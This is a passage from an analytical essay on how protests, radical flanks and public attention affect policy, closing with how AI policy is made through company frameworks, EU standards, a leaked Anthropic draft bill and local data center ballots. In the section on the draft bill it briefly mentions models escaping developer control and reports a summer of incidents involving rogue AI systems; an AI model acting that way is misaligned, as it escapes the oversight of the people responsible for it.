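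*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) reports that credible threats of revolution also led to early democratic reforms elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. But rulers who fear being overthrown have more reason to give way than a modern minister who fears another week of blocked roads. Modern governments can also learn what voters want from polls and elections, so they have less need to infer it from unrest.

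### Money for the moderates

Funders can respond to a radical group by giving money to its more moderate rivals. Haines argued in 1984 that this happened in the civil rights movement, where moderate organizations raised more from outside sources as Black Power activists became prominent and riots broke out in American cities. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and similar groups could offer worried donors a less alarming way to support racial equality.

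Haines's figures behind this argument, which cover 1952 to 1970, have large gaps. According to Morgan's review in Southern Changes, 46% of the outside income is estimated or missing. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality didn't disclose their complete accounts. The records of the NAACP and other moderates were fuller, so we can be more confident that their income rose than about how the total was divided across the movement.

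The Ford Foundation was one of the donors. Its grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to a Rockefeller Archive Center history (also published by Greater Diversity News as *Funding a Social Movement*). The history reports that the largest grants went to the NAACP and the National Urban League, another moderate group. One Ford program officer said the foundation preferred "rational" and "constructive" programs to "the man in the street".

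We would expect this from a funder that feared radicals, but there are other explanations. The foundation had new leaders, and its staff were pushing it to support racial justice more openly. Moderate groups' outside income had also been rising since 1957, years before the slogan "Black Power" or the major riots of the mid-1960s. Radicals can't have started that rise, though they may have accelerated it. Some donors probably gave because earlier campaigns had convinced them that the cause was just.

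Haines shows that moderates received more money in the period when radicals became prominent, but this is weak evidence that donors gave out of fear. A better test would compare donors who were close to a riot with similar donors who weren't. If fear mattered, donors close to a riot should have increased their gifts to moderates more than the others did in the following months. Letters and minutes from before the grants could also show whether trustees discussed the danger of further riots.

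Donors who gave more because they feared radicals may also have gained more say over what the organizations they funded did. *The Price of Civil Rights* links a major change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the twentieth century to its biggest funder at the time, the Garland Fund. An increase in income would still count as a positive radical flank effect by Haines's measure, even if the organization that received it ended up asking for less.

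### Staples and its moderate helper

Companies can also turn to moderates. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests unless it sold more recycled paper, the company asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. This may have let Staples respond without seeming to reward the people who had threatened it. A lower R plays this role in the model.

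Fear is a plausible explanation because the threat targeted one company and came with a specific demand that the company could meet. But the campaign could also have worked as a signal to managers that customers cared about forests and would buy recycled paper. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether Staples had its own market research and whether similar companies that weren't threatened made the same change. Asking for help also shows only attention to the issue, which is not yet a concession.

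Researchers have described similar patterns in other movements. Chenoweth and Schock cite work on American labor history which found that collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organizations mobilized. They also cite a study of the Texas women's movement, in which moderates found it easier to appeal to political elites after publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

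Cases like these show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. People are more likely to write about the company that contacted a moderate group than about the ones that ignored the threat or called the police. Chenoweth and Schock point out that most findings of a positive effect come from studies of a single movement, often in the United States. William Gamson instead drew a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. In his sample, less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant groups with the same interests were also present.

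### Campaigns with armed flanks

Chenoweth and Schock's study of 106 campaigns is also less open to the criticism that it selected successful cases. They looked at whether an armed group was active during each campaign, and whether that group had emerged from within the campaign or existed separately.

| Armed flank | Campaigns | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 10 (53%) |
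| From within the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 60% of those without one. This difference could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate 33 points lower with an armed flank to 4 points higher. The simple comparison is therefore consistent with serious harm but not with much benefit, although the two groups of campaigns may have differed in other ways.

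Armed flanks may harm campaigns by reducing participation. After adjusting for population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, and larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. Violence may have made joining a peaceful protest seem more dangerous. But Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that people may instead have taken up arms because a peaceful campaign had failed to attract enough support.

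Under the concession model, armed threats might fail to help such campaigns because the campaigns were asking rulers to give up power or territory, which made K enormous. If K is 200 and L is 100, conceding is never worthwhile, however much it would reduce the violence. The ruler then has to choose between tolerating the campaign and repressing it. A government that only has to change a planning rule faces a much lower K, so we can't infer from this evidence how it would respond.

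Positive and negative effects can also average out to near zero. Chenoweth and Schock looked more closely at four campaigns with armed flanks. They found strong negative effects in the two that failed, in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. In the two that succeeded, in the Philippines between 1983 and 1986 and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994, the armed groups had both positive and negative effects. Because the researchers deliberately chose two successes and two failures, these cases can illustrate how armed flanks work but not how often they help.

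*The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023), a later review of the field, concludes that organized armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while unarmed collective violence has more ambiguous effects. Rioting is a form of unarmed collective violence, which may be why the English and American evidence on riots is so hard to reconcile. Road blockades in which nobody gets hurt fit neither category, and far fewer systematic studies have examined what governments concede after them.

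## How does one audience's reaction change another's?

Voters, sympathizers and officials react to one another as well as to protests. A minister who would have given way to a blockade may refuse after seeing how angry it makes voters. A mayor who sends police to attack a peaceful march may turn voters in other cities against the mayor's side. So we can't work out a protest's overall effect by measuring its effect on each audience separately and adding up the results.

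### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a blockade lowers support for a policy by 2 points among the general public and raises it by 1 point each among sympathizers and policymaking elites, all on the same scale. How much each change matters depends on who makes the decision.

| Audience | Effect | Weight in a ballot | Weight in a closed negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | −2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
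| Sympathizers | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Policymaking elites | +1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **−1.1** | **+0.7** |

The total is (0.7 × −2) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = −1.1 for the referendum and (0.1 × −2) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) = +0.7 for the private negotiation. The same blockade therefore hurts the movement in the referendum but helps it in the negotiation.

This calculation assumes that elites ignore the public. Suppose instead that every one-point change among the public moves elites by 0.6 points in the same direction. The effect on elites becomes 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.2, and the total for the closed negotiation falls to −0.14. The public still has a direct weight of only 0.1, but it now also affects the outcome through elites. With these numbers, the blockade helps in the negotiation only if elites move less than 0.5 points for each one-point change among the public. Elites might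 follow the public because angry voters make it riskier for an official to seem to reward the radicals.

Even this version may be too simple, because it assumes a gain in one audience can make up for a loss in another. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) cites research on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements suggesting that protest rarely changes policy unless public opinion is favorable and the movement has political allies. If a movement needs both, losing one could cancel most of the benefit of having the other.

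### How protests in the 1960s reached voters

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States and the news coverage, speeches in Congress, public concern and votes that followed. It counts both legal marches and disruptive tactics such as sit-ins as nonviolent. Its main dataset on violent protests covers events with at least 30 participants that caused detectable injuries or property damage.

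Nonviolent protests tended to come just before increases in front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, while violent protests tended to come just before increases in those about riots. Wasow found this pattern in 274,950 headlines from seven newspapers and about 400,000 pages of the *Congressional Record*.

The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. In August 1967, about 41% named "social control", a category that covers answers about crime and disorder.

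Wasow used Granger causality tests to find out which changes came first. Such a test can check, for example, whether yesterday's headlines and protests together predict today's headlines better than yesterday's headlines alone. Nonviolent protests helped predict headlines, congressional speech and public concern about civil rights. Violent protests helped predict headlines and speeches about riots, but not public concern about social control. Wasow suggests that monthly polling data may have been too coarse to detect a link between violent protests and public concern.

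Wasow also tested mismatched pairs, such as nonviolent protests and headlines about riots, and found no significant link in 17 of 18 cases. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show that protests caused the coverage, because a murder could set off a protest one day and fill the front pages the next. Speeches in Congress also helped to predict news coverage, which suggests that influence ran in the other direction too.

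Wasow compared each county's vote across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. A county counted as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. According to a summary by PoliSciData, nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6–2.5% in nearby counties. Violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Wasow had no measure of local news in each county, so the study can't show directly that protests affected voters through news coverage.

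#### When officials overreact

Wasow also compared newspaper articles about protests where only the police were violent with articles about protests where only the protesters were. Police violence against peaceful protesters brought more coverage, and the articles still used the language of rights. When only the protesters were violent, the articles focused on disorder.

Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of reporters. That reaction could then change the views of white moderates elsewhere, whose votes mattered to officials in Washington. A survey of Alabama's police chiefs would have shown only their hostility, not how useful it was to the movement.

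#### A different result for Just Stop Oil

Nonviolent disruption doesn't always lead to sympathetic coverage. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty examined British newspaper articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil between March 2022 and March 2025. A news database most often classified them as "civil unrest", followed by "crime/legal action". Articles about domestic politics mostly discussed how to deal with the protesters, with less on how to deal with climate change. The *Daily Mail* had used the term "eco-zealots" 1,068 times before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak applied it to the group in June 2023.

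One possible reason for the difference is that the sit-ins of the 1960s often broke the segregation rules they opposed, so people who read about the offense also learned about the grievance. But readers learned little about the oil licenses activists opposed from a report that they had interrupted a tennis match at Wimbledon. The political leanings of the press probably mattered too.

Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil drew attention to new oil and gas licenses and forced politicians to address the issue publicly. They found no sign that the group had turned the public or policymakers against the goal of net-zero emissions. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on the repression of protest were less clear. In this case, politicians paid attention even though the group had not won over the public.

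### The rain in April 1968

Wasow's evidence on violent protest has a weakness, because places where riots broke out may have been turning against the Democrats anyway. To address this, Wasow used the weather after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated on April 4, 1968. There were 137 violent protests within the month following the assassination.

People are less likely to gather outside when it rains. Rain in early April should also have no direct effect on how people vote in November. If both of these are true, the weather divided counties into more and less exposed ones almost at random. The method has two steps:

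1. Use rainfall in the week after the assassination to predict which counties were near a violent protest.
2. Test whether counties where the weather made violence more likely voted differently in November.

Wasow used rainfall as an instrumental variable and estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Simpler comparisons without rainfall gave a drop of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

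Rain before the assassination had no clear relationship with the vote, and neither did rain later in April, when few protests took place. We would expect this if rain affected the vote only by preventing protests. But rain could also have kept people away from peaceful vigils for King, in which case the method would partly measure the effect of the vigils.

Other researchers doubt the method itself. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, lists 194 ways weather might affect the outcomes social scientists study other than through the cause they have in mind. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a blog post about using rainfall to study rallies, points out that neighboring counties share the same weather, so a sample of 2,758 counties may be worth only five or ten independent observations. If the dry regions in one week of April 1968 happened to be those already moving toward the Republicans,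 the riots would wrongly appear to have caused the shift. Wasow's checks on other weeks make this less likely but can't rule it out.

The smaller estimate is therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect, although it depends more on Wasow having accounted for other differences between counties. Even a small effect could have mattered, because the 1968 election was close. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the April riots, using an effect of about two points, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in 75% of the simulations. Wasow assumed that every vote Humphrey lost because of the riots went to Nixon, but some may have gone to the segregationist George Wallace, in which case the riots helped Nixon less.

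### The public that officials imagine

Officials sometimes react to voters before an election. Wasow cites research by Vesla Weaver, who found that members of Congress received "torrents of constituent mail" in favor of an anti-crime bill in 1968. Even liberal Democrats felt they had to vote for it because the public was anxious about crime and riots. But the people who write to politicians are not a random sample of voters, so officials may get a distorted picture of how the public has reacted.

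Broockman and Skovron (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018) measured this distortion using 3,765 survey responses collected in 2012 and 2014 from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates. They asked each politician what share of people in the district supported certain policies, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion from a large national survey.

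Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. The error was largest on gun control, at more than 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

These politicians gave higher estimates in districts where support was higher, but their estimates were generally off in the same direction. Suppose that 40%, 50% and 60% of people support a policy in three districts, and their representatives guess 25%, 35% and 45%. The guesses put the districts in the right order, but the third representative wrongly believes that most voters oppose the policy. If a blockade then lowers support in that district from 60% to 58%, the representative may notice the drop and still not realize that a majority remains in favor.

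Broockman and Skovron suggest that the bias comes partly from who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office. They cite earlier field experiments that found that a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, could change how legislators voted.

Sympathizers can influence officials by changing what officials believe about public opinion, even if public opinion hasn't changed. Groups affiliated with the Tea Party tried this in 2009. One group's strategy memo advised supporters to "pack the hall" at meetings with their representatives, so that the representatives would feel that a majority opposed President Obama's agenda. Opponents of a protest can do the same. If a blockade prompts 200 furious calls and 20 friendly ones, an official may conclude that the blockade was a disaster for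 the movement, even if a representative survey would show that support fell by only two points.

In the worked example, the public's support fell by 2, but the effect on officials depends on how far they believe it fell. If they wrongly believe that it didn't fall at all, the effect on them stays at +1 and the total for the closed negotiation stays at +0.7. If they believe it fell by 5, the effect on them is 1 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2, and the total drops to −1.4.

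How officials misjudge the public may depend on their own views. *Elites misperceive the public*, a Niskanen Center interview, describes later research that found a large "false consensus effect", in which elites believe the public shares their own views. It gave less support to the idea that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is. Officials who agree with a movement might therefore underestimate a backlash, while those who disagree might imagine one. This would fit Leuschner's finding that left-wing politicians thought as many of their own voters were among the squatters as among peaceful protesters.

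Broockman and Skovron studied politicians who have to win elections, and note that these politicians' errors in estimating public opinion could shrink or even reverse as different groups become active. An appointed regulator may have little reason to estimate public opinion at all, or may rely on what elected politicians report.

### Weeks and years

The audiences also react at different speeds. A frightened official can act within weeks, but voters may have to wait years for the next election. A study that ends after a month could therefore record a concession and miss the election of a government that reverses it.

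These reactions can come close together, as they did in 1968. The Civil Rights Act of 1968 became law on April 11, a week after King's assassination. It banned discrimination in housing and also contained an anti-riot measure that conservatives supported. Congress was already considering anti-riot legislation in March, so the April riots can't be the only reason for that measure. Seven months later, voters elected Nixon, who had campaigned as tough on crime. Wasow suggests that the unrest may have made elites want more generous social policies while increasing popular support for repression.

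In other cases the public's reaction may fade before it can affect an election. The backlash against the Grand National protest had largely disappeared after six months. Favorable reactions may fade as well. Brehm and Gruhl found greater concern about climate change in the 14 days after German protests, and Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) notes that the rise came from people who had previously said they weren't concerned. A rise over two weeks could influence a minister who is deciding how to respond, but measuring it doesn't tell us much about an election the following year.

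A single blockade a year before an election may lose a movement few votes because voters have time to forget it, while a campaign that continues until polling day could lose it many more. But stopping that early may also remove the threat that would have made officials give way.

### What experts say about whom to target

Researchers who study protest disagree about which audience a movement should try to win over. Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys asked 120 academics about this and other questions in 2023. For *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, Social Change Lab invited about 100 researchers whose work it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. The results therefore reflect informed opinion but don't come from a random sample of the field.

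*Social Change and Protests* (2023), a survey by Apollo Academic Surveys, asked how effective nonviolent climate protests are when they target the public, the fossil fuel industry, the government, or less related places such as art galleries. Respondents generally favored targeting the institutions responsible for the harm, such as governments and fossil fuel companies, and 90% thought protests targeting the government were at least somewhat effective.

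Where activists protest doesn't necessarily show whom they hope to persuade. Blockading a ministry puts direct pressure on officials, but most voters will hear about it too. Activists who block a road inconvenience the public, perhaps hoping that people will then complain to officials. The question put to the experts also defined effectiveness broadly, as anything from media coverage to policy change, so we can't tell from their answers which audience they thought would respond.

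Another question came closer, with respondents rating how important various intermediate goals were for influencing government policy. These goals included making public opinion more supportive and winning over local or national policymakers. Apollo published the individual ratings of 39 respondents who added comments. About a third rated public opinion higher, about a third rated policymakers higher, and the rest rated the two equally. People who comment may not be typical of all 120 respondents, but such an even split doesn't suggest a consensus among the full group.

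Some of the comments help explain the split. Lisa Mueller, a political scientist at Macalester College, wrote that progress on one goal can help with another. Media coverage can raise awareness, which can change how people vote and therefore which politicians a movement has to win over. She gave Wasow's study as an example. Colin Davis, one of the researchers who studied Just Stop Oil, argued that when the public already supports what a movement wants, gaining more support matters less than drawing attention to the gap between public opinion and policy.

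The experts' view of disruption also depended on public support. For issues with high awareness and high support, such as climate change, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective. For issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccines, only 30% did. They were split on issues with low awareness and low support, such as animal advocacy, with 48% calling disruption effective and 42% ineffective. Even for climate change, 45% agreed that disruptive protests cause a backfire effect. The two answers on climate are compatible if some disruptive protests help and others do harm.

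Two respondents described conditions in which the public might matter less. Kevin Gillan of the University of Manchester suggested that expertise, and perhaps business support, could outweigh public opinion in policy areas that depend on technical questions. Mattias Wahlström of the University of Gothenburg wrote that a movement focused on lobbying behind the scenes might depend more on elite allies than on public awareness. Neither addressed how closely officials in such areas watch the public, and in the worked example, changing only that factor turned a gain into a loss.

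## Is AI policy made in quiet venues dominated by experts?

The idea that AI policy is made in quiet venues dominated by experts combines two claims, that few voters are paying attention and that experts make the decisions. Either can be true without the other. Residents can pack a hearing on a data center that no AI expert attends, and a company's lawyers can draft a bill that ends up in the headlines. If both claims are true, as seems plausible for such a technical subject, public opinion might count for little, and a movement could annoy the public without hurting its cause as long as it impressed the experts.

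### Why low attention favors business

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the theory of quiet politics by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes, so managers care a lot about these rules, while most voters have never thought about them. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they favored, often despite substantial political opposition. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), Culpepper concludes that business loses power over an issue as the issue's political salience rises. He defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter, relative to other issues (quoted in *Quiet politics*, 2011, a review of the book).

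By this definition, quiet politics doesn't have to be secret. A committee that publishes all its minutes still counts as quiet if hardly anyone reads them.

Low attention helps companies in several ways. Politicians win few votes by spending months studying takeover law, so most rely on people who already understand it, many of whom work for the companies. Journalists rely on the same people. Governments also tend to hand the details to expert committees, whose members can then shape which options anyone considers.

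The review describes a Dutch example, the Peters Committee of 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, and companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but unions had none. It made 40 voluntary recommendations on how companies should govern themselves, and companies essentially ignored them. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper argues that it gave managers what they most wanted, because their takeover defenses survived.

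Groups other than business can benefit from deals made away from public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research showing that powerful Danish unions do well out of such deals. An AI safety organization with good contacts in a ministry might too. Companies are also weaker when they disagree, because governments can play them off against one another. AI companies disagree openly about regulation.

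### What happens when voters notice

In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Culpepper and his coauthor Taeku Lee about how scandals turn quiet issues into loud ones. One of their examples is the EU's data privacy law. Culpepper says that in 2013 Google had more lobbyists working on the bill than the European Commission had staff, and amendments were adding loopholes. Then Edward Snowden revealed how closely large technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. European politicians suddenly had to answer to angry voters, and the bill became the toughest privacy law in the world.

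The same revelations produced no comparable law in the United States. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and its own intelligence agency was at the center of the scandal. By the time officials had a proposal, which technology companies had helped to weaken, public anger had faded. Public attention therefore seems to matter most when legislators are already working on a bill.

A scandal is also more likely to create shared demand for new rules if people agree on what caused it. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly agreed that its founder had committed fraud. But left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed his morals, so no shared demand emerged.

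Companies that lose a policy fight in public can continue it where fewer people are paying attention. Californians approved a strict privacy law by referendum in 2020. According to Culpepper, Amazon then wrote a weaker one and gave it to a Virginia legislator, who copied it into a bill that passed.

### Rules that companies and specialists write

The AI rules made most quietly are probably companies' own safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Company leaders decide what goes in, consult whomever they like and can revise the text later. State laws have begun to limit this freedom. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but still lets them decide most of what it contains.

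Agreements with outside evaluators work similarly. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to let a US government institute test new models before and after release, and both have worked with its British counterpart and with private evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has to negotiate over what it may test and publish, and very few voters will hear about those negotiations.

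In Europe, specialists are working out much of the detail of a law that elected politicians passed. Committees at the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, many of whose members work for companies, are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Regulators will presume that a company following the official standards complies with the matching parts of the Act, so a committee's choice of test can have legal force.

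The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gave independent experts a larger role. They chaired the drafting groups. About a thousand participants could comment, and model developers met separately with the chairs. Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused. Unlike the Peters Committee's recommendations, the code explains how to meet duties that bind companies whether or not they sign.

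The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, shows that a measure can get little public attention even when elected politicians vote on it. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were running late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These dates matter to companies that sell hiring software, but few voters follow compliance deadlines.

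One part of the package originated in a public outcry in January 2026 over sexualized images of real people that users had made with the chatbot Grok. The Commission hadn't originally proposed a ban on "nudification" apps, but the final amendment included one. As with the privacy law in 2013, the scandal came while a bill was already moving. But this time it added a ban on something voters could easily picture, and the delay to the high-risk rules still went through.

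### The Anthropic bill

The clearest recent US example of quiet lawmaking is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it had gone to "a small number of congressional offices" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026.

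According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court.

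Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both would override some state laws and require outside evaluators to assess AI companies. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic's version set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

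Low attention matters because only someone who knew the subject would have asked about details such as who licenses the evaluators. A headline saying that Anthropic wanted mandatory safety evaluations would have been accurate, and most readers would probably have approved.

Within days of the leak, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. The company had promised only to rewrite one part of a text that was not yet law, and it had not agreed to license evaluators or make dangerous models easier to block.

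The leak also opened the process mainly to other specialists. Bullock, Calvin and Hashim all follow AI legislation for a living, and there is no sign that ordinary voters were calling their representatives about evaluator licensing. Public concern may still have helped. Hashim argues that AI safety had become a much bigger political issue after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems and warnings from company employees, which made a weak bill harder to defend.

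Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account in December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the company's ideas in legislative language, that his team had gone beyond the task, and that he hadn't read the text himself. If so, legislators went to the company for a draft, much as Culpepper's theory predicts when officials lack expertise. Mowshowitz doesn't find such explanations convincing, because people in Washington take a circulated bill to be what its sponsor is asking for.

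Safety advocates wanted a stronger bill, but Amodei's post also drew some critics who wanted no such bill. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the post quickly received nearly 1.9 million views. Some readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all, and others accused him of using regulation to suppress open-source competitors. So people who open a quiet venue to the public can't choose who joins the debate.

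The FRONTIER Act was developed more openly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a discussion draft of the bill in June. By then, a safety group had already criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors didn't introduce the bill until July, so critics could read the draft and object beforehand without needing a leak.

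Most lobbying leaves far less evidence than Anthropic's did. *Feeling the Elephant* (Hillier) examined lobbying disclosures and concluded that large technology companies dominate the flow of information to congressional staff. But the filings are hard to interpret. Nearly all those that seemed to concern federal limits on state AI laws were about something else, mostly financial institutions. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, also describes extensive industry influence. It warns that this influence can lead to regulatory capture, where rules serve companies instead of the public.

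### State laws and campaign money

State legislation is more visible than the drafting of a federal bill, because legislators debate it in public and governors have to sign or veto it. But much of the work can still happen in private. In his December post, Amodei described his role in 2024 in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, worked with the company's lawyers on one of them, drafted most of a letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway.

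Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five other states, and that he believed the company had played a key role in Illinois. He said that for every opinion article he published, many similar things happened behind the scenes and took just as much of his time. This is one executive's account of his own importance, but it is useful evidence that a well-publicized law can still be drafted quietly.

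State AI policymaking may be getting less quiet as the parties take sides. *How new issues become polarized*, by Daniel Schiff and colleagues, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It notes that early AI policymaking in the United States had appeared bipartisan, and examines how a new issue becomes partisan.

Companies and investors also spend money on elections, whose results are hard for voters to miss. Amodei said that Anthropic had funded a counterweight to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. However, *The quiet campaign* reports that advertisements funded by the AI industry discussed immigration, health care and crime and never mentioned AI. If this is right, the companies spent heavily in a public venue, but a voter could see dozens of the advertisements without learning that AI regulation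 was at stake.

### The data center ballots

Data centers are the clearest exception to the idea that AI policy is made in quiet venues dominated by experts. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and data centers lost 40 of those votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). McCauley (2026) counts 47 measures in the year up to November 13, of which 46 limited development (*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

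Ohio had 21 of the November measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centers outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land. They could form a view on these issues without understanding how an AI model works, so technical expertise gave the companies little advantage.

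Even the financing of a data center, which councilors, bankers and lawyers normally decide, can be put to a public vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the city council approved two bond plans for a data center project, one of them worth up to $50 billion. Residents then submitted 425 signatures against each plan, enough to force a referendum.

These votes have limits as AI policy. They decide where a company may build but don't set rules for how it must test its models, and a company that loses in one town can try another. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Still, enough local refusals could raise the cost of computing power, and national politicians have noticed the opposition to data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat the same day, called his opponent "the face of data centers".

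### How much voters care about AI

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But Culpepper's theory depends on how important they find AI compared with other issues, and someone who holds this view can still vote entirely on food prices.

Polls that compare issues give a mixed picture:

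- In December 2025, AP-NORC asked Americans to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* found that about seven in ten named an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care.
- Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October 2026.
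- Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion.
- In exit polls in November, over half of voters called data centers a major factor, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

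These results are compatible if voters now take AI seriously but rank other issues higher. Voters who call AI a major factor when a pollster raises it might not bring it up themselves. Much of the concern also seems to be about jobs, inequality and electricity bills. A politician could address these concerns without taking a position on how to evaluate frontier models.

Voters also lack an obvious way to act on their views. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. This weakens the electoral threat to either party, but it may also leave room for opinion to change. Culpepper and Lee found that a scandal about ExxonMobil's climate research didn't sway Republican voters, who already had firm views on climate regulation. Fewer people have firm views on AI, although a partisan gap is opening. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect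 big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

More political attention might not produce more activism. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Leicht warns in *Seductive Salience* that as AI gets more political attention, the debate will be about politics rather than AI. Parties might take up the issue mainly to attack each other, which would end quiet politics without giving safety advocates the rules they want.

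### How genetically modified crops left expert hands

Europe's fight over genetically modified (GM) crops shows how quickly experts can lose control of a technical subject. Under a 1990 law, companies submitted each new crop for a scientific risk assessment, and officials from national governments then voted on it. Hardly any voters were following this process when the EU approved imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans in the spring of 1996.

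In March of that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. When the soybeans arrived that autumn, many Europeans had just learned to distrust expert statements about food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the crops, and in 1998 British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999 several governments announced that they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crops until 2004.

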